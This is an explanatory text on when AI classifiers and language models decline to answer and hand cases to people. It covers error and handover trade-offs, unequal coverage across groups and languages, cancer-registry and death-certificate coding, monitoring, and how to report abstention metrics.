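The result depends heavily on u. If ordinary software first detects 1,000 of the incomplete tickets by their missing transcripts and leaves the mood blank, only 200 incomplete tickets reach the model. The escape value then replaces 180 inventions with handovers but still causes 440 needless handovers, so it is worthwhile only if an invention is at least about 3.4 times as harmful as a handover. The software check is still worth having because it prevents 1,000 inventions at almost no cost. But a low false-abstention rate matters more when fewer incomplete tickets reach the model.

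This calculation counts all 440 needless handovers as a loss, although the model would have got some of those tickets wrong. It also assumes that a person can help. If nobody transcribed the call, staff can't tell how the customer felt either, so the best they can do is leave the field blank or call the customer. The system should therefore record why it declined. It can then return cases with missing information to whoever supplied the document and send low-confidence cases to someone who will read it. It shouldn't send either kind back to the model with an error message, because automatic retries made padded lists much more common.

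When staff can review only a fixed number of cases, confidence may be a poor way to choose them. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* simulated reviews of hospital codes that determine payments. Reviewing the 20% of cases with the lowest confidence reduced the payment impact of errors by 19.7%, no better than choosing cases at random (20.0%). Choosing the cases with the most money at stake reduced it by 43.2%. A code with fairly high confidence may therefore deserve review before a low-confidence one if it affects the bill much more.

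### Who bears the cost of abstention

A threshold that lowers the average error rate can help some groups much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five image and text datasets. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the system answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. The gap widened from 12 points to 20. When the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy for the worst group fell as the system became more selective.

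The groups with the lowest accuracy had unusually many confident wrong answers. The models had learned shortcuts that fail for some groups, such as relying on negation words to judge how two sentences relate. A threshold removes low-confidence answers but leaves confident mistakes in place. When the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate across groups before any abstention, raising the threshold improved accuracy for every group. That training requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

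Newer work on language models shows that some groups can also be disadvantaged by extra handovers. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial services, from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity, that choose from a fixed list and return a probability for each option. The test used 1,000 voice-assistant requests in each of 51 languages, with 59 possible purposes to choose from and a threshold of 90%. OpenAI's model correctly recognised "hey siri what's the time" as a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic reply.

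| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage in English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage in Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Coverage in Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| Highest error among answers, any language | 8.1% | 7.0% | 8.2% |

On every service, coverage was lower in all 50 other languages than in English. The models were also less accurate in most of those languages, which explains part of the gap. But even among requests they got right in both languages, the English version passed the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average. Checking only error rates would have missed this, because the answers that passed were rarely wrong in any language.

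Yao and colleagues point out that a calibration check can miss the difference too, because a model's probabilities may match its accuracy in each language even though they are lower in one than in the other. For OpenAI's model, the standard measure of calibration did not differ detectably between English and any other language. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if their confidence scores have the same distribution.

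Setting a separate threshold for each language did not close the gap between English and the other languages. When Yao and colleagues set each threshold to allow 5% errors among the answers given, coverage in English was still 17 to 19 points above the average of the other languages. About half of these thresholds also led to error rates above 5% on new requests, as expected, because a threshold that only just meets a target on one sample will often miss it on the next. A stricter procedure, which accepts a threshold only with 90% confidence that it meets the target, needs many more labelled requests. With 300 per language, it found an acceptable threshold in 63% of attempts for Microsoft's model and 55% for Perplexity's, but in only 11% for OpenAI's.

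Translating every request into English first worked better. At the 90% threshold, it cut the gap among correctly answered requests to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. With error held at 5%, English still led by 7 to 14 points. Most of the requests had been translated from English, which may have made them easier to translate back. But the gap was larger, at 25 to 33 points, for requests that people wrote in 16 African languages and other people translated into English.

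### Handover in two public systems

US cancer registries have used this kind of handover for years. They receive pathology reports as free text and need codes for details such as the site of the tumour and the type of cell. The software is a classifier that chooses among fixed codes, not a model that writes text, but the routing would be the same. SEER's *Screening for Reportability* (2025), a manual from the national cancer statistics program, describes three routes:

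- If the software is highly confident about the whole report, it enters all the codes. Accuracy on this route is above 97%, both for each field and for all fields together.
- If it is confident about each field but not about the report as a whole, it codes some reports and sends a random sample to staff as a quality check.
- If it cannot predict a required field, staff code the report.

Registries can also require staff to review certain combinations of codes, whatever the software's confidence score. For reports coded by hand, staff see up to three suggestions for each field, in order of confidence. The manual includes a warning that the scores are not probabilities and that all three suggestions may be wrong, so staff still have to read each report.

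According to slides from around 2024 by the US National Cancer Institute (NCI), the software coded 23% to 27% of pathology reports across 19 registries, with accuracy above 98% across all fields, and saved about 14,000 hours of work a year. It left the other three quarters or so to people. Even this low coverage was evidently worthwhile, because a wrong code would enter national statistics, while a handover only meant that people did the work as before.

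Coverage is much higher for death certificates. HHS's *MedCoder*, an entry in the US health department's list of AI systems, describes software that assigns codes for causes of death. The software raised the share of deaths coded automatically from 70–75% to over 85%. It rejects causes that are complex or often miscoded, and staff code those instead. The entry describes the automatic codes as accurate but gives no error rate, so we can't tell whether the higher coverage led to more mistakes.

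### Monitoring

Once a system is running, the answers above the threshold need checking most, because they go straight into the database without anyone seeing them. Staff correct the cases handed over to them, but those cases are harder, so their error rate can't be used to estimate the error rate among accepted answers. The developer needs to check a random sample of the accepted answers, as on SEER's second route.

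If the expected error rate among accepted answers is 4% and someone checks 200 of them each month, about eight should be wrong. Sixteen or more would occur by chance in fewer than one month in a hundred, so finding that many is a good reason to raise the threshold until someone finds the cause.

Coverage is easier to monitor because it needs no labels. If the share of declined tickets suddenly doubles, the documents may have changed or an upstream program may have stopped attaching transcripts. If that share drops to nearly zero, the model may have stopped using the escape value. Monitoring coverage separately for each language or customer type can reveal a problem that the average hides.

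The developer should also repeat the paired test whenever the prompt, schema or model changes. The provider may change the model without saying so. Yao and colleagues note that the name of the OpenAI model they tested does not identify a fixed version, so a developer can't tell from the name whether an old threshold still applies. Running the same labelled cases every week would reveal such a change.

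### What to report

A single accuracy figure is not enough to describe a system that can decline to answer. The table gives a fuller report for the 10,000 invented tickets, assuming the system also assigned the wrong mood to 304 of the answerable ones.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Format | JSON with an enforced schema; mood from a closed list of three |
| Escape value | "insufficient evidence", explained in the prompt |
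| False-answer rate | 10% (120 of 1,200 tickets without the information) |
| False-abstention rate | 5% (440 of 8,800 tickets with the information) |
| Coverage | 84.8% (8,480 of 10,000) |
| Error among answers | 5% (424 of 8,480) |
| Threshold | 80%, applied by separate software |

The report should give the number of cases behind each rate, because coverage and the error rate among answers both depend on how many tickets lack the information needed to answer them. Another company with fewer incomplete tickets could combine the false-answer and false-abstention rates with its own ticket counts. Yao and colleagues also recommend reporting coverage for each language at the threshold in use.

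Readers can then judge the system by their own standards. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a formula for the average score when a right answer earns 1 − t points, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns nothing:

average score = coverage × (1 − error among answers − t).

If a user needs answers to be at least 80% reliable, the ticket system scores 0.848 × (0.95 − 0.80), or about 0.13 points per ticket. If a user needs 95% reliability, it scores zero, the same as a system that declines every ticket, and the user would have to raise the threshold before using it.
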